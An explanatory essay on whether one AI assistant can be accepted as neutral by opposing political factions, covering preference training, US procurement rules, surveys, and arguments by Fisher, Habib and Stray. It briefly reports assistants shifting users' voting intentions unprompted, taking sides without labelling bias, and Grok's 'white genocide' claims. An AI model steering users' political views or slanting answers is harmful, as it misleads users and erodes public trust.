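# Can One AI Assistant Be Acceptable to Opposing Political Factions?

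## What the question asks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each company offers much the same product to people of all political views. Researchers, governments and the companies disagree about whether such a product can be politically neutral, and in particular whether groups with deep political disagreements could all accept the same assistant as neutral. The dispute draws on political philosophy, the mathematics of voting and experiments in which people judge the assistants' answers. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where two parties dominate, so findings about Democrats and Republicans may not apply to countries with different political divisions.

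Suppose someone asks an assistant whether abortion should be legal. It could answer yes, because a woman has the right to decide what happens in her body and because bans drive women to unsafe procedures. It could answer no, because a fetus is a human being whose life the law should protect like any other. Or it could give a balanced answer, which presents each side's case and endorses neither. Such an answer might give both arguments similar length and add that many people would allow abortion in some circumstances and forbid it in others.

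A "side" here means the people who hold one of the opposed positions on an issue. A side may differ from a faction, which is a lasting political camp, such as a party's supporters, that takes sides on many issues at once. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who usually votes Republican but refuses to vote for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement and places himself on the left on immigrants and refugees. An assistant that pleased the average Republican might well displease him.

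### Accepting an answer and accepting an assistant

An answer can be acceptable to a side without being its favourite. On abortion, no answer is likely to be the favourite of both sides, since committed opponents would presumably like an answer against legal abortion best, and committed supporters of abortion rights an answer in favour. But each side has an acceptable set, meaning all the answers to a question that it would accept, and one answer can be acceptable to both sides if their sets overlap.

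A balanced answer is the obvious candidate for one that both sides accept, but it may still fail. Someone who regards abortion as killing may object to a text that treats it as a matter for debate, and so may someone who regards it as a basic right. Finding out how many people react this way requires surveys and experiments, because intuition is a poor guide.

Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, warns in Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* against judging an assistant by whether it takes the side one likes, which "confuses partisanship for truth". (Hall advises Forum AI, which has an interest in the subject because it builds evaluations of assistants.) Hall's own standard has two parts, which can conflict. An assistant should present the strongest version of each position when an issue is open, but be decisive and avoid false balance when the evidence is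 overwhelming. Abortion calls for both, because whether it should be legal is largely a question of values, but the arguments on each side contain factual claims, about medical risk for example. An answer that treated both sides of every such claim as equally well supported would mislead.

Testing a text and asking its readers can also give different results about whether it is balanced. A lean is a systematic tilt of an assistant's answers towards one side. Testers can look for it in the text, for instance by sending the assistant matching requests from the two sides and comparing the answers, as some companies do. They can also ask readers. If an answer about abortion gives each side's case exactly 150 words, a word count will find no tilt, but an opponent of abortion may see one in the word "fetus", where she would write "unborn child". "Fetus" is the medical term, but that will not satisfy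 a reader who thinks it leaves out what matters. If the answer uses "unborn child" instead, the other side will object.

*Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (Fisher et al., 2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, states that what seems neutral to one person may seem biased to another, and that a moderate opinion is itself a political position. Complaints of bias can still reflect something in the text. If readers from both sides saw a tilt in the same direction, that would be fairly good evidence that the tilt was in the answers.

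Finally, a person may approve of the abortion answer and still reject the assistant. She may find that it argues for one side on immigration, or that it will joke about one party's leader but not the other's. She may distrust the company that makes it. A person may also accept an assistant despite disliking one of its political answers. Johnson told NPR that he uses ChatGPT for meal planning and help with job hunting. He may tolerate a political answer he finds slightly off because the assistant is useful to him in these other ways. So two sides' approval of the same text is only limited evidence that they would accept the assistant that produced it.

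### How an assistant gets its political manner

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text until it can predict how a passage will probably continue. From the arguments about abortion in that text, the model learns each side's reasoning and vocabulary, and how often each appears. At this stage it has no fixed way of handling politics, and tends to continue whatever opening it is given, whether that is a sermon against abortion or a speech for abortion rights. The choice of text matters, and outsiders know little about it. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5's training data: public material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. A reader cannot tell from this how much of the text came from politically slanted sources.

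Preference training then turns the model into something that answers questions. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer shows human raters two answers to the same request and asks which is better. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a single score and tends to score the answers raters preferred higher. The developer then adjusts the assistant towards high-scoring answers. If the raters like polite, two-sided answers to political questions, the assistant will learn to give such answers. If one rater prefers the case for legal abortion and another the case against, both judgments affect the same score, and the result depends on who the raters were and how many took each side.

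A developer can control the assistant more directly with written principles, such as a rule that it should not volunteer opinions on contested political questions. The developer can give these principles to raters as a guide, or have another model judge answers against them and train the assistant on those judgments. Someone still has to write the rule and decide which questions count as contested. Some people will dispute a list that includes abortion but leaves out the reality of climate change.

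Standing instructions, also known as the system prompt, come last. The company places this text before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and can rewrite it without retraining the model. Many assistants also have a memory of earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from researchers at Princeton, points out that even with memory off, a model can often receive a user's full name and approximate location. The researchers criticise studies that query a model through a programming interface, because these leave out additions that are part of the product people use. Acceptance depends on the assistant as people use it, with its training, standing instructions and memory.

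An assistant's default answer is the one it gives when nobody has instructed it on political stance. Defaults can change, or at least vary. In the conversation that NPR printed, Johnson reminded ChatGPT that it had once declined to discuss politics with him at all. This time, a few weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, it offered to compare candidates by whatever criteria he chose, and added that it should not tell him how to vote.

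### Why the question is now practical

In July 2025 political neutrality became a condition of selling language models to the US government. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, and its official text appeared in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, agencies may buy only large language models whose developers followed two principles:

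- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer truthfully when users ask for facts or analysis. They must put objectivity, scientific inquiry and accuracy about history first, and must admit to being unsure where the reliable evidence has gaps or conflicts.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

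The neutrality principle is mostly about what developers do and intend, and readers' reactions are not part of it. As written, it would let a developer build in a political judgment as long as users can readily find out about it. Vendors can meet this duty of openness by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. The only dogma the order names as an example is DEI, which is itself politically disputed. The preamble calls DEI "pervasive and destructive" and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. Supporters of DEI are unlikely to accept that description as a neutral starting point. The order also draws conclusions about whole models from a handful of bad outputs, much as an ordinary user might.

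On December 11, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, followed with memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. In it, the office's director, Vought (2025), repeated both principles but dropped DEI as the example. Agencies had to write the principles into new contracts, amend existing ones where practicable, and update their procedures by March 11, 2026. They must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. For some uses they may also ask for more, including the system prompt, an account of the training and the results of bias tests. The memorandum sets no threshold for separating neutral models from biased ones. It does not bind national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it there.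 It lapses after two years unless the director extends it.

Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns on AI policy, objects that vendors in effect assess themselves and that the largest existing contracts may escape review. She also reports that a coalition including her group told the budget office that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, breaks the executive order, citing, among other things, its claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. The administration kept expanding its use of Grok. Both the administration and these critics want neutral models, but they disagree about which models are not neutral.

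Both documents still bind agencies in late 2026, but officials have softened some of the contract language that puts them into practice. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, spent the year drafting a standard clause. Its March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles. By June, they had to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final version, effective October 19, drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments and most mentions of the "unbiased AI principles", according to K. Sophie Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological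 content" and suspend their use at any time.

Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to that phrase, saying that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Pentagon took a firmer position in an October 20 memorandum, calling compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplying template contract language that each part of the department may adapt (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

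These rules cover what the government buys, and under the order, the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Whether the rules also affect the assistants that the public uses depends partly on whether companies build separate versions for the government. Hickok notes that the public knows little about this.

Members of the public have begun to bring political questions to assistants, though estimates of how many do so depend heavily on the wording of the survey. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026. Twenty-one percent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. AP-NORC describes these numbers as "few". Change Research surveyed 1,892 people in May for Caucus AI's *Who's Asking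 AI About the 2026 Election?*, weighting the results to match registered voters, and found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. The Algorithms+Elections Project cites estimates of election-related use from 8% to 40% of adults.

General use of chatbots is much wider. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half of adults use chatbots, a quarter of all adults use them at least daily, and 13% get news from them. Six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so many people may read an AI-written account of a political question without asking an assistant for one.

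### Three views

Some writers hold that no single assistant can satisfy opposed groups, because every answer, and every refusal to answer, will strike somebody as taking a side. Stanford HAI holds a mild form of this view, that true neutrality is impossible but developers can approximate it. Others think both sides can approve of the same answers, and want developers to look for answers that win high and roughly equal approval from each. Still others think a shared neutral assistant is the wrong aim, even if someone could build it. The disagreement is partly mathematical. Theorems about collective choice show that no voting rule can meet certain sets of reasonable demands, and related results show that some measures of fairness cannot all hold at once, but writers dispute how far either applies to an assistant's answers. The disagreement is also partly about evidence on how people judge political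 answers and what training does when the raters hold opposing views. Writers also disagree about whether an assistant that remembers its users, and answers an opponent of abortion differently from a supporter, still counts as one assistant.

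## The view that no single assistant can satisfy opposed groups

Two position papers make the fullest case against a shared neutral assistant. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues from political philosophy and from how developers build models that no assistant can be truly neutral. *Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small mathematical model to argue that no assistant can satisfy every group when the groups' moral judgments conflict. These claims differ, since a person can accept an assistant she does not consider perfectly neutral.

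### Why an assistant cannot be fully neutral

Fisher and colleagues, whose paper is the basis for the Stanford HAI brief, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They think that every way of handling a political topic takes some position. A balanced answer on abortion invites the reader to weigh both cases calmly, and so affirms tolerance and civility, which are political values. Refusing to answer also takes a position, because inaction helps whichever side is already stronger. If an assistant will not discuss a ballot measure, for example, voters may hear mostly from the campaign with more money. Stray, Yang and colleagues defend a practical standard of neutrality in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), but even they concede that an assistant that answers at all probably cannot avoid taking some view.

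Fisher and colleagues also argue that no one could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because its effects on voters are too uncertain and outsiders cannot be sure what its developers intended. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training text and human raters introduce biases. A model also chooses its words partly at random, so it could be neutral on average and still give a slanted answer to a particular person.

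They also doubt that full neutrality is always good. The case for neutrality is that it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and that reasonable people disagree about which view is best. But many users prefer a model that reinforces their opinions, companies have free speech rights, and an assistant that presented every viewpoint would give users too much to read. If one side's sources are less reliable on some topic, treating the sides equally could also mean repeating more misinformation.

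The point about tolerance shows only that an assistant cannot be neutral between tolerance and intolerance. Supporters and opponents of legal abortion may both value tolerance, and an assistant might still be neutral between them. Fisher and colleagues similarly accept that a narrower kind of neutrality may be possible for people who already share values such as tolerance. In this kind of neutrality, the reasons for a principle do not depend on one idea of the good life being superior.

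### Whether neutrality comes in degrees

Fisher and colleagues support approximating neutrality by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in a 1986 book that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, which Fisher and colleagues also cite, reads the same book as arguing that we can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality.

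According to Iwasa, Raz considers someone neutral if they help or hinder the parties to a conflict equally, but it is hard to settle what counts as hindering. When Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay had no commercial ties with either. Suppose it could have sold them something that both could use but only one was short of. If withholding the goods counts as hindering the country that needs them, Uruguay must start supplying that country to be neutral. But on the ordinary understanding of neutrality, starting to supply it in the middle of a war would be a breach. Whether Uruguay is neutral therefore depends on the baseline used to judge help and hindrance, and Raz argues that there are always several baselines, with no rational ground for preferring one.

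Even calling an answer "closer to neutral" requires a baseline. Suppose 60% of the public takes one side of an issue. A developer could give the two sides equal space, or space in proportion to their support. Moving from an even split to 60–40 makes the answer more neutral by the second baseline and less neutral by the first. The choice of baseline may itself be political, though opposed groups might still agree on one even if philosophical argument cannot settle which is right.

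Iwasa adds an arithmetical argument. Suppose one person's ideal amount of something is −4 on some scale and another's is 6. A government that provides 1 is equally far from both. If a third person's ideal is 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would come close, because it is very far from everyone's ideal, but nobody wants it. The example also shows that a policy can be acceptable to everyone without being neutral. If each person would tolerate anything within 5 of her ideal, all three would accept 1, although it suits one of them perfectly and the others much less well.

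### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to the entire market of AI systems.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The assistant declines to answer. | Users may go without information they need. |
| Answer | Avoidance | The assistant offers related information but no direct answer. | The reply can confuse people, or hint at a view. |
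| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The assistant presents all reasonable viewpoints. | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may gain credibility. |
| Answer | Output transparency | The assistant may take a side but labels its bias. | A labelled answer can still sway people. |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The assistant treats similar questions alike, whoever asks and whichever party they concern. | It has little room for personal advice. |
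| System | Reflective neutrality | The assistant mirrors each user's own leaning. | It may reinforce what users already believe. |
| System | System transparency | The developer documents the system's biases. | The biases remain. |
| Market | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete, and users choose or compare. | Users may face contradictory answers, and some groups may be unable to afford a system of their own. |

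They compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness to all viewpoints and the user's control. None does well on all five, though uniform neutrality fails only on the user's control. Even avoidance can easily convey a view. If someone asks what share of the budget should go to schools and the assistant replies that the current share is 30%, some readers will take that as an endorsement of 30%.

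Reflective neutrality and neutrality through diversity are largely incompatible with a shared assistant, since opposed groups would receive different answers or use different products. The other techniques are compatible with one assistant for everybody. Fisher and colleagues sketch a decision tree for choosing among the four techniques that apply to single answers. Under this scheme, an assistant asked for opinions on gun control presents several viewpoints. "Who is the best president?" has too many possible answers for a balanced overview, so the assistant gives partial information or avoids the question.

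They also checked which techniques ten models used. On 150 political opinion questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99% of the time. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 69% of the time, and in 21% of cases it took a side without labelling its bias. These models are now old, and GPT-4o classified the answers, with people checking only a small sample. Still, the results suggest that getting a model to present several viewpoints was not the main difficulty. Fisher and colleagues did not ask whether people on opposite sides found the answers acceptable.

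### The *Mission Impossible* argument

Habib and colleagues model acceptance directly, with each group finding each possible answer to a question either acceptable or unacceptable. The assistant may vary its answers, so they describe it by the probability that it gives each one. It achieves "universal moral alignment" if every answer it might give is acceptable to every group.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that each group is consistent, meaning it has a settled verdict on every answer. The second is that the groups really disagree, so that on at least one question, one group accepts an answer that another rejects. The third is that the assistant gives no empty answers, because an assistant that satisfied everyone by refusing to speak would be useless. The formal version of the third assumption requires only that at least one group accept each answer the assistant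 might give, so it still allows a refusal if one group is content with it.

They conclude from these assumptions that no single assistant can align with all the groups, a result they call "mathematically inevitable". They present it as related to Arrow's theorem about voting, but their argument does not depend on that theorem.

The conclusion does not follow. Suppose there are two groups and three possible answers on abortion:

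- Answer A argues that abortion should be legal, and only supporters of legal abortion accept it.
- Answer B argues that it should be illegal, and only opponents accept it.
- Answer C gives both cases, and both groups accept it.

The groups' verdicts are consistent. The groups really disagree, because supporters accept answer A and opponents reject it. Answer C is not an empty answer, and it passes the formal test because both groups accept it. All three assumptions hold, yet an assistant that always gives C satisfies both groups.

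The argument by Habib and colleagues relies on a much stronger assumption about disagreement than the one they state. They state that some answer is contested, but in the argument they describe the groups' moral frameworks as "irreconcilably disjoint". People who disagree about whether answer A is acceptable may well agree that answer C is. The conclusion requires a question on which no answer is acceptable to every group. With two groups, that means their sets of acceptable answers do not overlap. With three or more, it can happen even if each pair of groups shares an acceptable answer.

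The result follows immediately from that premise, but is little more than a restatement of it. Elsewhere in the paper, Habib and colleagues are more careful and write that the overlap "may be empty". No theorem can settle whether it is empty on a given political question, because that is a fact about people.

### Mixing the groups' favourite answers

In their other two propositions, Habib and colleagues make stronger assumptions about disagreement. Under "strict intolerance", each group accepts only its own answer, which differs from every other group's. They hold that an algorithm that maximised social welfare would give each answer equally often. Two groups would each get the opposing answer half the time, while ten groups would each get an answer they reject nine times out of ten, so the assistant would be aligned with nobody.

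An assistant that always gave the same group's answer would satisfy as many groups on average as one that mixed the answers evenly, because every answer satisfies exactly one group. A welfare-maximising algorithm would therefore favour an even mix only if its objective also included treating the groups equally. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the name "random dictatorship" for a rule that chooses each group's favourite answer with a probability equal to the group's share of the population, which produces an even mix when the groups are the same size. The rule meets all four of the paper's conditions for combining preferences.

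Habib and colleagues also set a low bar for failure by calling an assistant universally misaligned if, for every group, it might give at least one answer that the group rejects. Almost any widely used assistant would fit this definition. For example, an assistant that upset gun owners with one answer about rifles and gun control supporters with one about background checks would be misaligned with both groups, even if they accepted everything else it wrote.

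Their final proposition replaces the yes-or-no verdicts with scores. Each group gives every answer a score between 0 and 1, and the assistant satisfies the group if its average score reaches the group's threshold. Each group scores its favourite answer 1 and every other answer at some low value below its threshold. Write ε for the low value, τ for the threshold and N for the number of groups. Under an even mix, a group sees its favourite 1/N of the time, so its average score is

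1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ε = ε + (1 − ε)/N

This average falls below the threshold once N is greater than (1 − ε)/(τ − ε). If the groups' thresholds differ, the even mix falls below all of them once it falls below the lowest.

Suppose each group gives 0.2 to answers other than its own and needs an average of 0.5. The formula gives 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so the mix should work for two groups but fail for three or more. With two groups, each sees its favourite answer half the time and averages 0.6, which is enough. The average drops to 0.47 with three groups and 0.28 with ten.

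An uneven mix would not satisfy all three groups, because their averages add up to 1.4 whatever the mix, and they would need 1.5 between them. But an assistant that ignored one group and alternated between the other two groups' favourites would satisfy those two, with 0.6 each, and leave the third with 0.2. In this example, treating the groups equally means satisfying none of them, which is a dilemma if the scores are right.

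The scores matter a great deal, though. If each group gave 0.4 to the other answers, an even mix would satisfy up to six groups. More importantly, Habib and colleagues apply the low score to every answer except a group's favourite, and so to any compromise. If every group instead scored a balanced answer at 0.6, an assistant that always gave that answer would satisfy all of them, however many there were. Mixing favourites would also be a strange way to run a political assistant. The assistant would argue for legal abortion to some users and against it to others, and a person who asked once would see one answer, not the average.

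Habib and colleagues add that a single group with sharp preferences is enough to make universal alignment impossible. This claim is too strong, because an uncompromising group prevents agreement only when another group rejects what it insists on. If one group will accept only one answer and the others can accept it too, the assistant can give that answer to everybody.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers the more general question of whether some mix of options can meet every stakeholder's minimum standard. Its focus is decisions about deploying AI systems, not political answers. In one example, two stakeholders each care only about their own option and want it at least 60% of the time, so no mix satisfies both. In another, with three stakeholders and three options, someone rejects each option on its own and an even mix also fails,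 but all three stakeholders accept a mix of 25%, 60% and 15%.

Choo and colleagues also draw a more practical lesson from failure than Habib and colleagues do. If no mix is acceptable to everyone, they take it as a sign that the options are inadequate and that the designers should add more. That advice suits language models well, because a developer can always try another version of an answer. Even if opposed groups have not agreed on any answer tested so far, they might agree on the next one.

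### When no answer suits both sides

The view that no answer can be acceptable to both sides is most plausible when one side rejects any mention of the other's case. Some people do react this way. Stray and colleagues found that conservatives on abortion, and liberals on cutting police funding, approved much less of a balanced answer than of one that took their side. The researchers attribute this to disapproval of "even including the other side". One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin". However, on each of the study's 20 issues, some answer won fairly high average approval from both sides.

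An assistant can be unable to satisfy both sides even if only one of them insists on hearing its own case alone. For example, if opponents of abortion accept only answers that present just the case against it, and supporters accept only answers that include the case for it, no answer is acceptable to both.

The form of a request can also rule out a compromise. If a user insists on a one-word answer to whether abortion should be legal, the assistant can't give a balanced one. The same problem arises when an assistant has to act, for instance by deleting a political post or leaving it up. In such cases there may be only two options, and each side may reject one of them.

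Much also depends on what people mean by accepting an answer. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes asking people whether an answer fairly represents their view among others, rather than whether it is the answer they want. More answers should pass the first test than the second. But people with strong opinions tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them, which researchers call the hostile media effect. Stray suggested that the best available answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side.

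The yes-or-no version of the *Mission Impossible* model gives each group a single verdict on each answer, so it cannot represent a share of a group, such as 20%. Real groups include both people who would accept a balanced answer and people who would not. If satisfying a group means satisfying every member, the pessimists are right for the uninteresting reason that someone will almost always object. If it means satisfying most members, the result depends on how many would reject a balanced answer.

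Habib and colleagues themselves recommend that developers record which answers each group would accept and which it would veto, instead of the comparisons that preference training usually relies on. Comparisons can hide common ground. If a supporter of legal abortion picks answer A over C, and an opponent picks B over C, neither choice reveals that both would have accepted C. Records of acceptance and vetoes would show on which questions the groups have no acceptable answer in common.

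## The view that both sides can approve the same answers

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks developers should look for answers that both sides approve. In February 2025 he published a rule for choosing among them. Under this rule, the same percentage of people on each side should say that an assistant's default answer on a controversial topic fairly includes their view, and that percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval. In May 2026 Stray and colleagues gave the rule a mathematical form and tried it out in a survey of Americans.

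The rule lets researchers measure neutrality. Stray would ask people only whether an answer represents their view fairly, but the survey used a more general statement, "I approve of this AI response", for its main results. Participants also rated statements such as "This AI response includes my view" and "This AI response is fair", and those who agreed with one statement usually agreed with the others. General approval is probably the harder test, since a person can find an answer fair and still dislike it.

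### How the rule picks an answer

Let s₁ be the approval score that supporters of legal abortion give an answer, and s₂ the score that opponents give it. Each score runs from 0 to 1. It can be the share of the side that approves or, as in the survey, the side's average on a scale from "strongly disagree" (0) to "strongly agree" (1). These two measures can differ. For example, if every member of a side neither agrees nor disagrees, the side's average is 0.5, but the share that approves is 0.

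Some invented scores show how the rule works:

| Answer | Supporters (s₁) | Opponents (s₂) | On the Pareto frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for legal abortion | 0.80 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Puts both cases well | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Puts the case for well and the case against badly | 0.60 | 0.45 | No |
| Refuses to discuss abortion | 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| Argues against legal abortion | 0.30 | 0.80 | Yes |

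An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative raises one side's approval without lowering the other's. The refusal treats the sides equally but is not on the frontier, because both sides give a higher score to the answer that puts both cases well. The answer with the badly put case is not on the frontier either, because a better version of that case would raise opponents' approval without lowering supporters'. The rule then picks the answer on the frontier with the smallest imbalance, measured for instance by |s₁ − s₂|. In the table, that is the answer that puts both cases well.

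Stray and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, exactly one point on the frontier gives the two sides equal scores. For the answer that argues for legal abortion, s₁ is 0.50 higher than s₂, and for the answer that argues against it, s₁ is 0.50 lower. Each step along the frontier from the first answer to the second gains some approval from opponents and loses some from supporters. If the frontier has no gaps, the difference must be zero somewhere between them. Only one point can have equal scores, because if one answer scored 0.50 with both sides and another scored 0.60 with both, the first would not be on the frontier. Several differently worded answers could still share the scores at that point.

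The argument requires the frontier to include some answers that score higher with supporters and others that score higher with opponents. Suppose opponents of abortion distrust assistants so much that every answer on the frontier scores higher with supporters. Then no answer on the frontier scores equally with both sides, and the rule can only pick the one that comes closest. A clumsy answer that scores 0.20 with supporters and 0.30 with opponents doesn't change this if other answers score higher with both sides, because it isn't on the frontier.

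The other assumption, that the frontier has no gaps, is plausible for answers of a paragraph or more, since a writer can reword them in many small ways that each shift approval slightly. It fails for a question that allows only "yes" or "no". Researchers can test only a few answers, so which one they choose may depend on how they measure imbalance. If one answer scores 0.40 and 0.80 and another scores 0.75 and 0.38, the second has the smaller difference, but the first has the higher minimum.

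The argument does not guarantee that the equal score will be high. It is consistent with Stray's guess that an answer on whether the war in Gaza was a genocide would get 20% approval from each side. In the research proposal *Politically Neutral AI*, Stray (2025) counts it as an advantage that the rule still identifies a fair answer when no answer can win high approval. But if four in five people on each side reject an answer, the assistant has treated the sides equally without being acceptable to either. Surveys are needed to find out how often this happens, though in the 2026 study at least one answer on each issue scored above 0.60 with both sides.

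No company could survey the public about every question its users ask. Stray therefore suggests training a model to predict how each side would judge an answer, and using the predictions to adjust the assistant. This model resembles the reward model in ordinary preference training, but it makes a separate prediction for each side.

### Two alternatives that Stray rejects

A simpler idea is that a neutral assistant should leave people's opinions as they were, but training a model to do this would teach it to withhold relevant facts or even to lie. Stray describes an experiment from early 2024 in which people discussed politics with several language models. Nobody had told the models to persuade, but the conversations made participants up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Biden. A developer could respond by training a model until its conversations left voting intentions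 unchanged, but this would penalise every change of mind, including those that good evidence produced. AI safety researchers described a similar problem in 2016, in which a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings would also resist changes that others make.

Stray concludes that a shift towards one candidate does not by itself show bias. The shift is a reason for complaint if the model left out important information, but if one side had better arguments, people should be able to find them convincing.

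Stray also rejects objectivity as a standard, because a text can mislead while containing only true statements. An answer on abortion might describe the dangers of illegal procedures at length and leave out fetal development, or do the reverse. Somebody has to choose which facts matter, and the facts alone don't determine that choice. He thinks the idea of "objectivity" is so incoherent that raters' judgments of it wouldn't be useful in training.

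Stray and colleagues cite earlier research on news in which people's ratings of objectivity, fairness, accuracy and honesty tended to rise and fall together. If so, asking raters whether an answer is fair may not differ much from asking whether it is objective. Stray's rule is distinctive because it counts the sides separately, so a large or enthusiastic side cannot outvote the other.

### Why equal approval

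Stray and colleagues draw on John Stuart Mill, who held that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". An assistant that followed Mill would present each side's strongest case. Persuasiveness alone can't identify that case, because deception can persuade, and there is no widely accepted test for telling fair persuasion from manipulation. Stray and colleagues leave that judgment to the two sides. They expect people to disapprove of an answer that argues their own case weakly or the opposing case dishonestly.

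This may not always work as Mill would want. Stray and colleagues themselves expect people to find an answer less fair when it makes stronger arguments for the other side. If good arguments for the other side lower readers' scores more than good arguments for their own side raise them, the highest score that both sides give equally could go to an answer that states both cases mildly.

They also appeal to John Rawls's idea that we should choose principles without knowing our own position in society. Someone who did not know whether she would support or oppose legal abortion would have a reason to want an assistant that treated both sides alike. The rule also makes the lower of the two scores as high as possible, much as Rawls would arrange inequalities to benefit the worst off.

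A more practical argument comes from conflict mediation. Stray quotes a mediator who aims to be "multi-partial", which means favouring everyone equally rather than no one. Such a mediator takes each party's account seriously without treating the parties as morally equivalent. Lena Slachmuijlder (2025), in *The AI changed my mind. Should it?*, supports the comparison from her experience in peacebuilding. She thinks neutrality is rarely achievable in severe conflicts. However, Stray and colleagues note that mediators with known ties to one party sometimes succeed, so people may be able to trust an assistant that openly holds a view.

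Stray and colleagues see neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides. They would rather have one source of information that everybody trusts than several rival sources, each trusted by one camp, because a society that cannot agree on basic information will find its other disputes harder to resolve. They accept that some AI systems should argue for causes, but argue that the public also needs some widely used assistants that people on all sides trust.

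### Wikipedia's neutrality policy

Stray presents maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, which he considers a success. He quotes a passage that treats fairness as the empirical question of whether editors can write an article so that all the major participants in a dispute agree that it presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits. The participants do not have to agree with one another.

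The policy also contains a rule of "due weight", which is different from equal approval. Editors must represent the significant views published in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence in those sources, regardless of how many people hold them. If half the public believed something that hardly any reliable source defended, Wikipedia would give it little space, while an assistant following Stray's rule would seek that half's approval as much as the other's. Wikipedia's record is therefore only partial evidence for his proposal.

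The two parts of the policy conflicted over the question Stray uses as his example. In November 2025 Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales criticised the article "Gaza genocide" for stating as fact a claim that is "highly contested", according to Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025). Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, reports that he wanted the article to note that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had both made and rejected the charge. Other editors, who had spent a long time weighing the evidence, told him to argue his case like anyone else. Wales's wording resembles the kind of answer Stray expects to do best, which gives the arguments for and against without reaching a verdict. The editors could reply that due weight does not require them to treat a question as open just because powerful parties dispute it.

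In *Revive the original neutrality policy*, Wikipedia's other co-founder, Larry Sanger, objects to the rule of due weight itself. His 2002 version of the policy required editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute" and never imply that one side was correct. He accepts that an encyclopedia must leave out cranks, but argues that people with different worldviews disagree about which views are significant and which sources are reliable. He thinks editors have built the outlook of secular, progressive academics into Wikipedia by settling those questions in advance.

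Britta Gustafson, a longtime Wikipedia editor, defends the rule in Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026). In her experience, it leads editors to look for better sources when someone disputes a claim, which improves the article. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but it will not persuade someone who disagrees with the editors about which sources are better.

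### Who counts as a side

Stray avoids the dispute about sources by counting people. A position deserves a place in the answer if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people. The sides may differ by issue, and there may be more than two, though he thinks researchers can probably handle at most three to five when they test answers. The argument that an equal point exists covers only two sides, but with more, researchers can still use the rule to look for the answer on the frontier with the least imbalance.

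Stray and colleagues chose two sides for each issue by hand, but suggest that developers could identify the sides from survey data. One method, proportionally representative clustering, picks k positions to represent n people and guarantees representation to any sufficiently like-minded group of at least n/k people. With five positions, a group would need to include at least a fifth of the population to have this guarantee, so a view shared by 15% of Americans, or tens of millions of people, might be left out. Raising k would protect smaller groups but make answers longer, and the method does not determine what k should be.

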